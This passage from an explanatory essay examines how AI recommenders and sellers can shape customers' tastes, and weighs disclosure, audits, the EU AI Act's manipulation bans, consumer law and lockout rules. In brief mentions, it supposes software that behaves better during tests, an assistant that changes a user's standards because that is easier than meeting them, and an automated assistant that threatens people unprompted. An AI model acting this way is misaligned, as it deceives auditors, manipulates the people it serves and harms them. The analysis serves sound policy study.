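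A person who dislikes mushrooms may wish he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that protected his current tastes would not help him. People also care how their tastes change. They may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about food but object to being tricked into it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what tastes it has inferred for them. Someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could then correct the system if it had wrongly inferred a new passion for them.

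This would be useful, but a warning is only as accurate as the system's forecast of how the person will change, and people who see warnings all day stop reading them. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then respect them. The train shop could make this harder by asking a new customer, before recommending anything, whether she wants a new hobby and how much she would want to spend on it. A year later, it could show her what she said.

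Even so, Ashton and Franklin are right that designers can't reliably tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without asking users.

### Protecting the customer from the offer

Disclosure is the mildest safeguard for the offer itself, and the evidence for it is discouraging. In the book experiment, labels and a warning barely reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness. A customer can learn from a label that somebody paid for the recommendation, but not what she would lose by accepting it. Showing the cheapest comparable product next to the sponsored one might help more, although comparable products are easier to identify for flights than for novels.

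A stricter rule would let sponsors buy space beside a chatbot's answer but forbid them to influence the answer. That would target the advice, which in the book experiment had much more effect than placement. The rule is hard to apply when a shop owns the chatbot. No sponsor pays the shop, but it may still prefer to sell the products with the highest profit margins, and it can favour them by choosing which products the chatbot can find.

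An outside auditor could look for such favouritism by posing as a customer many times, changing which product is sponsored and checking whether the advice changes too. This would catch bias that a search for false statements misses. Auditing preference shaping is much harder because it would take months of randomised trials on the shop's real customers. Some software may also behave better during a test. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned uses of AI give such a system as an example of deception.

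The buyer could instead use her own software to search several shops and choose by her rules. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest if she pays for the software and it takes no commission. But she would have to give it clear rules, since telling a chatbot to serve the customer didn't reliably work in the flight-booking tests. Software that learns from her satisfaction could also end up changing her standards if that is easier than meeting them. And an assistant with a record of all her purchases holds more private information about her than any one shop does.

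### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The first of them, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation and has four conditions, all of which must hold:

- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
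- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets these conditions, but they don't bind the courts.

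In the Commission's view, the ban covers software that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback even if nobody wanted it to, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. This reading is close to the philosophical view that a company can manipulate people by not caring how its software persuades them.

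Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm, but regulators don't need to show that the system impaired an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could still break the first ban.

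A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

### The train shop under Article 5

The shop uses an AI system, so it meets the first condition. The second is harder to judge. The shop shows the wagons openly and says nothing false about them, so its method isn't deceptive. But the guidelines describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their values. A lawyer could argue that a pattern spread over three weeks does this, even though each page is visible. The pages could also count as purposefully manipulative if they work by making people feel compelled to complete a set.

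The third condition depends on what the collector understood. She wouldn't have bought so many wagons without the starter pages, but that is true of any successful advertisement. The Commission treats personalised recommendations as persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it. The shop's algorithm is not transparent, which counts against treating its recommendations as persuasion.

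The shop would probably escape the rule because it wouldn't meet the fourth condition. Each collector spent £285 more in the year than she otherwise would have, on a hobby she may well enjoy. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected matters, but the effect on each person must also be significant, so a regulator couldn't add up 400 modest sums and call the total a significant harm.

The answer could change if the software learned to pick out compulsive buyers who then ran up serious debts. If it exploited people who were already deep in debt, the second ban might apply too.

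The scope is deliberately narrow because the Act accepts ordinary advertising as legitimate. The Commission considers it manipulative to secretly read shoppers' emotions and offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. But even that breaches Article 5 only if it is likely to cause significant harm.

### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

EU consumer law has no such threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful if it is likely to cause the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. A seller can break the rules even with accurate information by presenting it misleadingly.

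This suits the train shop better, but the average consumer is legally defined as reasonably well-informed and careful, and 96% of the shop's customers never became collectors. The shop could therefore argue that its pages have little effect on the average customer. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument somewhat in 2024 by accepting that an average consumer may also have cognitive biases.

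On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the existing rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. According to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*, the proposal would ban "dark patterns", designs that push people into purchases, and make digital contracts easier to cancel. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before it becomes law.

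Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the Act's ideas, including rules on addictive design, but leave open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices. Before the proposal appeared, Goutbeek (2025) reported in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others had objected that existing EU law already dealt with these harms. The 2005 directive covers many of them in principle, but under a specific ban regulators do not have to prove each time that a particular design is unfair.

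American enforcement relies heavily on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency considered this test when it investigated the shutdown of the Revolv hub. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down an FTC rule that would have made subscriptions easier to cancel. The court found that the agency had skipped a required step in making the rule.

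Neither Revolv nor Prime involved a change in anyone's tastes. An agency can show from the page itself that a cancel button was hard to find, but it would need something like the decisive experiment that no company has yet published to show that a shop had created a want.

### Weakening the hold over a product

Once a customer is attached to a product, a safeguard can still reduce what the seller can demand. The most the figurine's owner would give up was the chance that the maker would carry out its threat, multiplied by her loss if it did. Different safeguards reduce the chance or the loss. The figures below are invented.

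| Safeguard | Chance of shut-off if she refuses | Her loss | Most the maker can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $300 | $270 |
| Offline mode that keeps most of the figurine's features | 90% | $60 | $54 |
| Right to move its voice and memories to a $25 rival | 90% | $25 | $22.50 |
| Large fine for a wrongful shut-off | 10% | $300 | $30 |

An offline mode protects the owner even if the maker goes bankrupt, but it can't preserve features that need a server. Switching to a rival product works only if someone sells one. A fine has little effect on a company that is about to close, and such a company is the most likely to abandon its customers.

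EU law already offers some protection. A 2019 directive requires sellers of goods with digital elements to provide the updates that keep them working as promised, for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. The Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security updates, with its main obligations due to apply from December 2027. However, security updates don't help when a product stops working because its maker has closed the server it relies on. A stronger rule would make the company release the software needed to run the product without that server. Letting owners bypass a product's lock would cost companies less. The makers of the Cellmate, an internet-connected chastity device, recommended opening it with a screwdriver.

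Lenders need different rules, because a lock that they can never use gives borrowers no reason to pay. The law could allow lockouts only for a debt that the borrower agreed to, and require advance notice, a quick appeal to a human and an automatic release when the payment arrives. USASF, the American car-loan company, had some rules of this kind and broke them thousands of times. Automatic compensation for every wrongful lockout would give lenders a reason to check their software. The court in the USASF case accepted $500 as the harm from each disabled car, which would be a reasonable starting amount.

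### Secrets and threats

A company can't reveal or lose records it no longer has. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but the right doesn't protect them if the company fails to erase the data. Ashley Madison sold its customers a "Full Delete" for $19, and the FTC alleged that it kept some of their data for up to a year afterwards. In 2016 its owner paid $1.6 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and several states.

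Deleting data by default is safer than waiting for customers to ask, though it can't remove copies that thieves have already taken. It also conflicts with auditing, because an auditor needs old records to check whether a shop turned its customers into collectors. A company could do both by giving the auditor records without names and then deleting its own copies.

If a seller makes a threat, criminal law may apply. In England and Wales, blackmail means making an unwarranted demand with menaces to gain money or property or make someone else lose it. The figurine maker's demand for a false story about a café would probably qualify, because the story would cost the café money. A demand for a favour that didn't affect anyone's money or property might not qualify.

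American federal law has a similar gap. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), a man threatened to expose a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended an investment. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't extortion under the main federal statute, because a recommendation isn't property that one person can obtain from another. Leland Gaunt, who asked for pranks as well as cash, might have had a defence under that statute for the pranks, though other laws may cover such threats.

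Extortion law depends on victims coming forward, and people with something shameful to hide may not. It also usually requires intent, so if an automated shopping assistant made a threat without instructions from anyone, a prosecutor might struggle to find a person to charge. Regulators would then need a rule making the company responsible for failing to prevent such threats.

### What strict rules would cost

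A complete ban on lockouts would hurt some of the people it is meant to protect, such as the Ugandan families who could borrow for school fees because of the lock. Limits on how lenders use the lock would preserve much of that benefit, but every limit makes lending a little less profitable and may lead lenders to turn away the riskiest borrowers.

Strict limits on shaping would deprive people of good recommendations. A music service that could never shift a listener's tastes would keep playing the songs she already knows, and she might never discover opera. Some people also sign up for software, such as a language course or an app for quitting smoking, because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

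Rules against harmful changes in taste also risk paternalism, because regulators need a view about which tastes are worth having. Officials may favor opera over model trains, for example. An adult who knows how a shop got her interested in model trains and still loves the hobby has good reason to resent a rule that would have prevented it. Rules about sellers' methods are easier to defend, because they let people acquire any taste as long as the seller doesn't deceive them or exploit a compulsion.

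*Constructive Alignment* suggests that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a small shop with a simple list of recommendations would face fewer than a companion app that someone talks to for hours a day. How strict a rule is could also depend on what customers would lose under it. A ban on starter pages would deprive some people of a hobby they love. But the law could forbid a shop to demand a five-star review in return for leaving a customer's trains running without depriving anyone of a loan or a good recommendation.
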